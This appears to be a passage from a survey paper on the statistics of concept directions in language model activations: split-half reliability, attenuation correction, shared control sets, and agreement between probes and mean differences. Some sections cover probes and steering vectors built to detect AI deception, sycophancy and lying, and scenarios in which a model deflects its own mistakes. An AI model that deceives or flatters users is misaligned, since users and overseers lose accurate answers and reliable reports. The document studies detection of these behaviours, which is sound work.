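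Suppose activations with and without the concept both have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, with no correlation between coordinates. The difference between the two class means is $r$, with length $\delta$, and the separation $\rho = \delta/\sigma$ is this length in units of the standard deviation per coordinate. Each class has $n$ examples, so each half contains $n/2$ examples from each class.

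An average of $n/2$ activations has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate. The difference between two such averages has twice that, $4\sigma^2/n$. The direction from the first half is therefore $a = r + e_a$ and the direction from the second half is $b = r + e_b$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are independent errors with mean zero. The dot product is

$$a\cdot b = \delta^2 + r\cdot e_b + r\cdot e_a + e_a\cdot e_b ,$$

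and the last three terms average zero, so the errors don't change the dot product on average. They do make the vectors longer. The squared length of $a$ averages $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$, because each of the $d$ coordinates adds its own noise variance. Dividing the average dot product by the average squared length gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a,b)] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d} .$$

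The same argument gives a cosine of $1/(1+2/\kappa)$ between directions estimated from two independent samples of the full size $n$, and $1/\sqrt{1+2/\kappa}$ between a full-sample direction and the true one.

| κ | Between two halves | Between two full samples | Full sample and true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
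| 200 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Varshney checked the formula against simulations in eleven settings, and the largest error was 0.0015. With 512 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, the directions estimated from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.22 when the separation was 3 and 0.97 when it was 30. Quadrupling the number of examples raises the similarity as much as doubling the separation.

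A separation of 3 standard deviations would usually count as large. A classifier using the true direction would label about 93% of activations correctly. The direction estimated from all 512 examples per class has a cosine of 0.6 with the true one, so the classes are 1.8 standard deviations apart along it, and a classifier using it is about 82% accurate. An estimated direction can therefore classify well even when split-half agreement is only 0.22.

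The formula hardly depends on the assumption of equal variances. The amount by which noise lengthens the vectors on average depends only on its total variance, so for a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ replaces $d\sigma^2$. The spread around the expected value does depend on how the variance is distributed across directions. If most of the noise lies along one axis, the errors of the two halves mostly point along that axis, in either the same or opposite directions, so a single split can give a cosine far from the formula's value.

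Estimating the separation from data requires a correction, because noise also lengthens the measured difference between class means. In 2,048 dimensions with 256 examples per class, Varshney found that the uncorrected estimate averaged 5.0 when the true separation was 3, and 4.0 when it was 0.5. In the second case, using the 4.0 in the formula would give an expected split-half agreement of 0.34, when the actual value is about 0.01. Subtracting the known contribution of the noise, $d\sigma^2$ times the sum of the reciprocals of the class sizes, from the squared estimate removes most of the error.

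### Comparing a subset with the whole

Researchers sometimes measure a direction's stability by comparing an estimate from a small sample with one from a larger sample. Braun did this for 36 datasets, using the average of 500 activation differences as the reference. For most datasets, the estimate's cosine with the reference reached 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, so Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

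The subsets appear to come from the same 500 pairs, however, so each subset shares its errors with the reference. If the differences were pure noise, a subset of 100 would still have a typical cosine of $\sqrt{100/500} \approx 0.45$ with the average of all 500. By the same algebra, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs implies a cosine of about 0.76 between two independent sets of 100, and 0.95 at 150 pairs implies about 0.86 between two independent sets of 150. This agreement is decent, but that much estimation noise would noticeably lower a measured cosine between two concepts.

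### Refusal directions and quantisation

Varshney measured the separation for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions. The positive class was 256 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, and the negative class was 256 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Across six layers, the separation ranged from 33 to 61 and the split-half agreement from 0.978 to 0.994. The agreement predicted by the formula was within 0.0008 of the measured value in each layer.

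Varshney describes these values as the agreement between two independent runs, but each half contains only 128 examples per class. Two runs with 256 examples per class would agree at 0.989 to 0.997.

High agreement is unsurprising here because the two datasets differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness, and all of these differences add to the separation. Some of the Alpaca instructions originally referred to a passage that the prompt didn't include. Fixing these instructions changed the separation from 40.9 to 34.3 in layer 4 and from 54.9 to 59.0 in layer 20.

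Varshney tested whether a refusal direction survives quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Varshney extracted the direction from 89 prompts per class in the full-precision model and again in simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

| Copy | Cosine with the full-precision direction | Split-half agreement within the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
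| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

In the 4-bit copy, the cosine is three standard deviations below the split-half agreement, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 across 200 random splits. Varshney concludes that quantisation rotated the direction. The cosine corresponds to a rotation of about 15 degrees.

The test is conservative because both directions come from the same prompts, so their sampling errors are largely the same and should mostly cancel, whereas the halves have separate errors and are smaller than the full sample. Without a rotation, the cosine should therefore have been well above 0.98. Varshney measured the reference inside each copy because quantisation adds errors that vary from prompt to prompt, which could make the copy's direction noisier without rotating it. The 8-bit result rules out only a deficit large enough for the test to detect. The evidence comes from one model and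 one pair of datasets.

Varshney uses the same reasoning to question a cosine of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili published in 2025 for the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B before and after quantisation. They didn't report $n$ for it. Applying the separation from Qwen to Llama's 4,096 dimensions, Varshney estimates a split-half cosine of 0.958 to 0.984 with 100 examples per class and 0.996 to 0.998 with 1,024. The published value is well above the estimate for the smaller sample but no higher than the estimate for the larger one.

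The two directions probably came from the same prompts. If so, the split-half value is again a conservative reference, and the cosine would be near 1 if quantisation changed nothing. Without $n$ and the separation, a reader can't tell whether the 0.004 shortfall from 1 is noise or a real change. Shared errors could also hide a change, because if the separation were small, both directions would consist mostly of the same noise and their cosine would be high whatever quantisation did to the concept. But if the separation in Llama is similar to that in Qwen, the noise is too small to hide a change this way, and a cosine of 0.996 puts the directions only about 5 degrees apart.

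### Sentiment directions in three languages

Agreement is much lower when there are fewer texts and the contrast is subtler. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* measures agreement for sentiment in English and two West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, the researchers used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They tested AfroLlama, a Llama model adapted to African languages, and three sizes of Gemma 4.

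They chose the layer with the highest agreement on ten topics, then measured agreement at that layer on the other fifteen. Each of the 100 random splits kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half, so the halves had 28 and 32 pairs. With activations from the final token, the agreement of difference directions was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 comparisons the researchers could complete across twenty ways of dividing the topics, although the comparisons reuse the same texts. Yoruba and Hausa words also break into more tokens than English words, but with only three languages the researchers can't separate this possible cause from others, such as the amount of training data in each language.

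Sentiment classifiers still worked in Yoruba. In the smallest Gemma model, where agreement was 0.10, a probe labelled 62.5% of messages correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also compared difference directions with probe directions on the same splits, converting the probe weights back to the original units. The table lists both agreements for final-token activations, with the difference direction first.

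| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.858 / 0.516 | 0.708 / 0.298 | 0.105 / −0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.877 / 0.676 | 0.764 / 0.292 | 0.432 / 0.180 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.812 / 0.397 | 0.609 / 0.148 | 0.216 / 0.116 |
| AfroLlama | 0.741 / 0.481 | 0.590 / 0.332 | 0.365 / 0.133 |

Probe directions agreed less than difference directions in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that met the study's criteria, and in 17 of them the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. The comparison somewhat favours difference directions, because the researchers chose the layers by the agreement of difference directions and used one fixed penalty for the probes. Even so, two English sentiment probes with a cosine of 0.5 could easily be estimates of the same direction, while two difference directions from the same texts with that cosine probably differ by more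 than noise.

### Agreement that doesn't come from the concept

Repeated estimates of a direction may agree because they all capture something other than the intended concept. The language study also computed a direction from short to long messages, and accepted a layer only if the absolute cosine between this direction and the sentiment direction was below 0.15. Without this rule, it would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba when averaging over tokens, where the agreement was 0.943 but the sentiment direction's cosine with the length direction was 0.997.

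Random halves can also share a source of error. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (Huang, 2026) describes this problem in genetics experiments where researchers switch off a gene in some cells, let the cells multiply and measure the effect. Many of the measured cells descend from a few original ones, so a random split puts relatives in both halves. In one large screen, the measured effects of changes that should have done nothing pointed the same way in the two halves almost every time, but only half the time in independent replicates, and measuring more cells did not help.

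Prompts have the same structure when a researcher generates hundreds of them from a few templates. Suppose there is no concept difference, but each template adds a small difference between its positive and negative versions. A random split puts every template in both halves. As the number of prompts grows, ordinary noise averages out and the template differences remain, so the agreement between the halves approaches 1. Splitting by template avoids this. The language study split by topic for the same reason, but three authors per language wrote the messages, so one author's style could still appear in both halves.

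Two emotion directions can look considerably more similar when they are estimated from the same speakers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions in a speech-processing model from recordings of ten speakers. It compared directions built from one half of the speakers with directions built from the other half. The paper attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions to the shared speakers.

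When estimated from separate speakers, the anger direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with the surprise direction. For happiness, the cosines were 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. If the surprise direction is about as reproducible as the anger direction, the underlying cosine between them is about $0.60/0.65 = 0.92$, so these recordings barely distinguish anger from surprise, although 0.60 alone would suggest only partial overlap.

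### Correcting a cosine for noise

Dividing by the agreement in this way is a version of the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. For directions it follows from the derivation above. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the true directions for two concepts, and suppose the errors in their estimates are independent. The errors leave the average dot product at $r_A\cdot r_B$ and lengthen each vector. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the expected cosines between two full-size estimates of each concept, then

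$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_A R_B} .$$

A split-half agreement $s$ comes from half-size samples, so one first has to convert it to the full size. The Spearman–Brown formula does this:

$$R = \frac{2s}{1+s} .$$

Substituting $s = 1/(1+4/\kappa)$ gives $R = 1/(1+2/\kappa)$, which is the value in the table for two full samples.

If both concepts have a split-half agreement of 0.5, the formula gives $R = 1/1.5 = 0.67$ for each. An observed cosine of 0.6 between the concepts has a corrected value of $0.6/0.67 = 0.9$. With these sample sizes, two identical concepts would have an expected cosine of 0.67.

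Dividing by the half-sample value without converting it first is an easy mistake, and here it would give an impossible 1.2. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) divide by half-sample reliabilities in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, which studies whether the geometry of an attention head predicts the effect of editing it. They warn that the result is a diagnostic and not a calibrated estimate. In the smaller Pythia model they tested, the division raised a correlation from 0.149 to 0.231. Converting the reliabilities to the full sample first would have given about 0.19.

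Another way to account for noise is to compare the observed cosine with the highest value that noise would allow. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the cosine between a false-negative direction and a false-positive direction, using the split-half agreement of each direction as the reference instead of 1. This method requires no division, so it can't produce a cosine above 1, but split-half agreement is a slightly low reference for a cosine computed from all the patients.

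### When the correction misleads

At low reliability, small errors in the agreement cause large errors in the corrected cosine. The Yoruba agreement of 0.10 in the smallest Gemma model had a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30. Suppose two concepts have the same agreement and an observed cosine of 0.15. The corrected cosine is 0.82 if the agreement is 0.10, 0.33 if it is 0.30, and 1.6 if it is 0.05. If the agreement is negative, no correction is possible.

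In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores for the difficulty of training images separately within 100 classes of about 500 images each. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the average squared error of the plain correction is infinite, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero. This holds even if the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate training runs.

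Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time and did no better than never correcting. With 500 units, it more than halved the average squared error, from 0.105 to 0.048.

Li and Ni studied correlations across images, whereas a cosine sums over coordinates. A model's thousands of coordinates should make the estimates steadier, but in an anisotropic space the participation ratio is a better guide to the number of independent coordinates. That ratio was only around 10 at the end of the prompt in the models Reblitz-Richardson measured. Basavaraj and Kumar treat reliabilities below 0.3 as too low to interpret a small correlation, and 0.3 seems a reasonable minimum for directions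 too.

The formula for the full sample also assumes that each half contains the same signal plus independent noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption for brain recordings in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. Researchers in that field use the same formula to estimate the limit on how well any model could predict a noisy signal. The paper found that existing methods underestimate this limit, each in different settings. Dividing by a limit that is too low makes the corrected value too high.

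Shared errors are a more common problem because concept datasets often reuse prompts. These errors add to the dot product of the two directions, so the observed cosine is no longer an attenuated version of the true one. Li and Ni found in a simulation that a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the corrected value by 0.15.

The language study compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from the same messages after machine translation into English and back. In all 15 combinations of model, language and token choice, the cosine was higher than two directions with independent errors should reach, even if the underlying directions were identical. For Hausa in the smallest Gemma model, with final-token activations, the cosine was 0.889 and the expected maximum was 0.814, so the corrected cosine is 1.09. The errors are not independent because the back-translated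 messages keep many accidental features of the native ones.

With separate human translations of English messages, the observed cosine was 0.464, and dividing it by 0.641 to correct it gives 0.72. The interval for the observed cosine ran from −0.04 to 0.97, and the correction does not narrow it.

### What a shared control set does

Many studies contrast several concepts with one set of neutral texts. This saves effort, but every direction then includes the same control mean. If concepts $A$ and $B$ have means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and the control set has mean $\mu_C$, the two directions are $\mu_A - \mu_C$ and $\mu_B - \mu_C$.

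If the three means are equally far from one another, the two directions are sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine of 0.5, like the language contrasts that both start from English. The value is not always 0.5, because the control set may be unusual. Measure each class mean from a common centre, and let the three offsets be perpendicular, with length $s$ for both concepts and $c$ for the control. The dot product of the two directions is $c^2$ and their squared lengths are $s^2 + c^2$, so

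$$\cos = \frac{c^2}{s^2 + c^2} .$$

The cosine between the directions for two unrelated concepts is 0.8 if the control is twice as far from the centre as the concepts are, and 0 if the control is at the centre. When the concept texts are all first-person messages, a control made of neutral encyclopedia sentences could easily be farther from the centre than the concepts are.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested how sharing a negative class affects probe directions in OLMo-2 1B. It trained probes for six unrelated concepts, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality. When all six used the same 40 neutral statements as the negative class, the average cosine between the probes was 0.53. When each concept had its own matched neutral texts, the average was near zero, and all six probes still classified perfectly. Six probes for kinds of moral concern, also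 trained with matched neutral texts, averaged 0.26. This is clear evidence of overlap relative to the matched baseline, but a reader who had only the 0.53 for comparison would have dismissed it.

Even if the three classes have identical true means, each estimated class mean has a random sampling error, with total variance $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ for $n$ texts. The error in the control mean enters both directions, so their dot product averages $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. Each direction also contains the error of its own class mean, so its squared length averages $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. The cosine is again about 0.5, and collecting more texts in every class doesn't change it, because $n$ cancels.

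Enlarging only the control set reduces the cosine expected from noise alone. With $k$ times as many control texts as texts per concept, it is $1/(1+k)$, which is 0.2 for four times as many and 0.1 for nine times. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom (2008), in *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*, give this formula for medical trials that compare several treatments with one placebo group. In the heart-failure trial they analysed, a drug and an implanted device had different effects overall. Yet their effects relative to placebo had a correlation of 0.92 across seven groups of patients, compared with the roughly 0.55 expected from sharing a placebo group. They suspect that chance variation in the placebo group produced much of the pattern.

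Giving each concept its own random half of the neutral texts removes the shared noise, but not the effect of where the neutral class lies. Matched neutral texts address both. *Diversity by Design* (2025), a study of models that predict the effects of gene changes, suggests a different reference, the average of all altered cells, because an unrepresentative control group made the effects of different genes look alike.

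The equivalent for concepts is to subtract the average of all the concept means from each one. This removes the control from the comparison but introduces a smaller, negative bias. With $m$ unrelated, equally distant concepts, the cosine between any two directions is $-1/(m-1)$, which is −0.2 for six concepts and −0.05 for 21. With only two concepts the directions are exactly opposite, so the method needs a fairly large set of concepts.

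The correction for attenuation also fails when two concepts share a control set. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular true directions, each with a split-half agreement of 0.5, and the control and concept classes are of equal size. From the table, κ is 4, so the squared length of each true direction is $4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. Noise adds $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ to the squared length of each estimate, and the shared control error adds $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ to their dot product. The expected cosine is therefore $1/6$, or 0.17. The correction divides this by 0.67, which raises it to 0.25, although the true cosine is 0.

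## Comparisons of extraction methods applied to one concept

Two methods can give different directions for the same concept even when they use the same model, layer and texts. Published cosines between a difference direction and a logistic-regression probe range from about 0.2 to 0.99. Much of this variation can come from how researchers fit the probe, so these cosines are weaker evidence about the concept than they appear.

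### Published cosines between probes and mean differences

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the highest cosines. For honesty, the researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. Each scenario had two prompts, one telling the model to report the mistake and one telling it to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each response, computed both directions in every layer, and averaged the cosines over layers.

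In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used the two methods to find a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall, using 400 prompts split evenly between mathematics problems and trivia questions. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 in layer 1 and fell to its lowest value near layer 15. Nabi gives that minimum as about 0.73 in one place and above 0.75 in another. Both directions still separated the two groups almost perfectly at that layer, which Nabi attributes to the groups being so far apart that many different directions can separate them.

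The lowest cosines come from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning, inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and used probes to predict which activations would make the model answer correctly. They then multiplied the probe weights by the covariance matrix, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, to get a direction known in neuroimaging as the activation pattern. This pattern had a cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference, but the probe weights' median cosine with the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

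| Model | Concept | Training data | Cosine of probe and mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Compassion | 50 prompts | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | 50 scenarios | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion | 50 prompts | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Honesty | 50 scenarios | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning or recall | 400 prompts | 0.85 (average of 28 layers) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Leads to a correct answer | Reasoning tokens, 25 tasks | 0.30 (with the pattern) |
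| Qwen 2.5 7B | Leads to a correct answer | Reasoning tokens, 25 tasks | 0.23 (with the pattern) |

The dot product of $\Delta\mu$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is always positive, so the two methods give directions with positive cosine similarity on any dataset. Chance baselines for unrelated vectors therefore don't apply to this table.

### What regularisation does to a probe direction

Training usually minimises the average prediction loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights. At the minimum, the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$, and data are unlimited, the balance is

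$$\lambda w = e\,\Delta\mu - c\,\Sigma_W w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \propto \Big(\Sigma_W + \frac{\lambda}{c} I\Big)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

Here $e$ is a positive number that affects only the length of $w$, and $c$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the texts, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to each text. The solution belongs to Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions between the two kinds, with ridge $\lambda/c$.

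In the two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues, the ridge alone moves the cosine from 0.45 to 1:

| Ridge λ/c | Probe direction | Cosine with mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 99% |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.2) | 0.64 | 98% |
| 0.3 | (1, 0.67) | 0.83 | 96% |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 0.97 | 95% |
| 10 | (1, 0.03) | 1.00 | 93% |

The probe that has the highest cosine with the mean difference is the worst classifier, because the penalty stops it from using the second channel to cancel noise. The two directions at the top of the table, (1, 0) and (1, 2), rank texts similarly despite their low cosine. Their scores have a correlation of 0.90 across both classes.

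The equation also shows why the same software setting can have very different effects. Researchers usually set a parameter $C$, where $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$ for $n$ training texts. With $C = 1$, λ is 0.01 for 100 texts and 0.0001 for 10,000, so collecting more data moves the probe away from the mean difference. The same penalty is also effectively 16 times weaker if the activations are four times as long. The typical lengths that Sadeghi and Becker report for LLaMA and Gemma differ enough to make this factor 16 million.

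The ridge also depends, through $c$, on how well the probe separates the classes. A probe that is 80% sure of every text has $c = 0.16$, and one that is 99% sure has $c \approx 0.01$, which makes the ridge 16 times larger. The researchers attribute the 0.80 for honesty in Qwen to class overlap. Their probes had a penalty ($C = 1$), so more overlap weakens the ridge and lets the covariance count for more. Without a penalty, overlap alone would not rotate the probe, since the direction is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ however short $\Delta\mu$ is. Longer activations in Qwen could have the same effect as overlap, although the 0.98 for compassion in the same model suggests that scale is not the main reason.

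These formulas are only a rough guide when there are fewer texts than dimensions. A probe can then separate the training texts perfectly whatever their labels, and its direction depends on which texts were sampled. Nguyen and colleagues found such perfect separation for every probe they trained.

The equation also explains the cosine similarity of 0.99 between the activation pattern and the mean difference. With a weak penalty, $\Sigma_W w$ is proportional to $\Delta\mu$ for any labels. The 0.99 is a useful check that the covariance accounts for the tilt in the weights, but the activation pattern isn't an independent estimate of the direction.

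### Standardised inputs and different tokens

Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe. The penalty then acts in standardised units. Translated back to the original ones, the solution is

$$w \propto (\Sigma_W + \rho D^2)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and ρ is the ridge in standardised units. A strong penalty no longer returns the mean difference. It returns the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance.

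In the earlier worked example, two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1 and a mean difference of (10, 1). A strongly penalised probe trained on raw activations points along (10, 1), so its cosine with the mean difference is 1. If the probe is trained on standardised activations and its weights are converted back to the original coordinates, it points along (0.1, 1) and the cosine is 0.20. Without this conversion, the weights are (1, 1) and the cosine is 0.77. The conversion divides each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies it before comparing two probes.

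Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five directions for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed a mean difference and a logistic probe from the last relevant token, and again from all relevant tokens. The fifth direction came from a logistic probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The other two logistic probes used standardised inputs and a penalty of λ = 10. Training data ranged from 306 facts for deception, each with an honest and a deceptive system prompt, to 1,368 replies per class for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim).

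The paper presents the cosines between the five directions as a heat map for each behaviour. Each map mixes several effects, because two entries can differ in estimator, tokens and possibly units. The paper's detection results suggest that the choice of tokens matters at least as much as the estimator. The table gives the AUROC on data unlike the training data. AUROC is the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

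| Direction | Deception (layer 12) | High stakes (layer 20) | Sycophancy (layer 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Mean difference, all tokens | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, all tokens | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, learned weights | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

For deception, switching the logistic probe from the last token to all tokens adds 0.15, while switching from the mean difference to the logistic probe on all tokens adds 0.04. All fifteen directions scored at least 0.885 on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, so testing only on those examples would not have revealed how differently the directions behave elsewhere.

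### Four vectors for one behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for mentioning a hint in four ways, which differ much more than a probe and a mean difference do. Two of the vectors are mean differences. The contrastive vector comes from the model's own responses, which a judge model sorted by whether they mentioned the hint. The synthetic vector comes from template-written responses that mention the hint or ignore it. The other two vectors come from gradient descent, which adjusts a vector until the steered model assigns high probability to a target text. The specific target mentions the hint, while the generic one is only a resolution to consider any hints in the problem.

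The cosines below are for one hint on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hint is a claim that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. All four vectors for a model come from the same layer.

| Pair of vectors | Gemma-3 4B (layer 3) | Qwen-3.5 9B (layer 9) | Gemma-3 12B (layer 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Contrastive, specific | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
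| Contrastive, generic | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Synthetic, specific | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic, generic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Specific, generic | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The optimised vectors are almost as dissimilar to the mean differences as random vectors would be under the isotropic baseline, but they are clearly similar to each other.

The two mean differences use the same formula, so their disagreement in the smaller models must come from the texts. The contrastive vector is probably noisier. Probes only weakly predicted from GPQA activations whether a response would mention the hint (AUROC 0.61 to 0.70), and some contrastive groups had only 41 responses, compared with 260 to 290 in each synthetic group. If two full-size contrastive estimates had a cosine of 0.3 with each other, and two synthetic ones had a cosine near 1, the expected cosine between a contrastive and a synthetic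 estimate would be only about 0.55, even if the underlying directions were identical. The contrastive groups can also differ in ways that the templates don't, such as the difficulty of the questions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the vectors' effects by scaling each to length 5, adding it at every generated token and measuring the change in how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. The four methods had similar effects. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, all four raised the rate by 0.24 to 0.28 in Gemma-3 12B. They conclude that vectors can produce similar behaviour without sharing a direction.

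The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it appears. The cosines come from GPQA and layer 15, where the contrastive vector raised the rate by only 0.06, with a 90% interval of ±0.09. The large effects on MMLU come from different vectors at layer 10. In the two smaller models the effects were mostly near zero, and vectors with little effect will produce similar steering results even if their directions differ. The steering experiments cover only these four constructions, with no random vector of the same length for comparison.

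### Whether agreement shows a real concept

Nabi argues that the average cosine of 0.85 between the two directions is stronger evidence of a real structure than either direction's accuracy, because the two methods work so differently. One subtracts averages, while the other optimises a classifier that could in principle find any direction that separates the classes.

But both methods start from the same activations and labels, and the probe direction is largely a function of the mean difference and the covariance. They can agree closely when there is no concept at all. Suppose a researcher assigns labels by coin toss, with enough texts to estimate $\Sigma$ well. The mean difference is then pure noise with covariance proportional to $\Sigma$, and its typical cosine with the unpenalised probe is about

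$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}}} .$$

Even when labels are shuffled, a difference-of-means direction and a linear probe direction can have a high cosine similarity. If half the principal axes have a variance of 4 and the other half a variance of 1, the expected similarity is about 0.80 for a weakly penalised probe. If all the variances are equal, it is 1. A strong penalty raises the similarity when the variances differ. Real activations have much more unequal variances, which lowers the similarity for weakly penalised probes. Refitting both methods on shuffled labels would measure the actual value and takes very little compute.

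Shuffling the labels can't reveal a confound, however, and Nabi's controls suggest there is one. A classifier that uses only word frequencies separates the reasoning prompts from the recall prompts with 96% accuracy. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, and both methods would find a direction for that difference. The cosine is highest in layer 1, where Nabi suspects that both methods pick up surface form. Nabi acknowledges this limitation and claims only to have separated these two groups of prompts. That claim is suitably limited, but the agreement between methods doesn't strengthen it.

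The sycophancy data of Bajwa and Poesio allow a similar shortcut. Every sycophantic reply repeats the user's answer, but so do 29% of the non-sycophantic training replies, because the user was right. A detector based only on repetition would rank a sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie it with the 29%, for an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$. The five directions scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on held-out mathematics questions, about what repetition alone would give if those questions have a similar share of correct users. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this. On the training topics the directions scored 0.93 to 0.98, so they capture more than repetition there.

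Templates can also raise the cosine between directions for different concepts. When Nguyen and colleagues built synthetic vectors for four hints at a middle layer, the average cosine between them was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen. This similarity may come from a general tendency to mention hints or from the templates.

Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they use different texts with different flaws. The contrastive vector in Gemma-3 12B comes from the model's own reasoning and the synthetic vector from templates, so their cosine similarity of 0.80 is more informative than the 0.99 between a probe and a mean difference from the same 50 prompts. But both methods contrast text that mentions a hint with text that doesn't, so the direction they share could represent a willingness to disclose influences, or just talk about professors and their opinions.

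## Tests of whether the cosine predicts transfer and steering

The cosine between two directions is useful if it predicts how they behave, even when nobody knows exactly what they share. Researchers have compared cosines with transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one kind of text works on another, and with steering results.

### Truth probes tested on other kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe for one kind of truth also detects others. It uses true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. It also uses two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to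 play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie.

For each kind, they trained a logistic-regression probe on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on the others. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind. Transfer among the five kinds of truth was good, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements, but the truth probes reached only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. Of the probes trained on lies, the sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitional statements. The expectation-inverted probe reached about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it ranked a true and a false statement in the wrong order about 72% of the time.

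A linear fit on the covariance-weighted cosine between two probes, with Σ computed from the test data, predicted these AUROCs with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The squared rank correlation, which measures only whether pairs with higher cosines transfer better, was 0.95 for the weighted cosine and 0.75 for the ordinary one. The ordinary cosine is therefore a fairly good guide to which pairs transfer better, but its value is hard to interpret because it was near zero for most pairs, whether they transferred well or badly.

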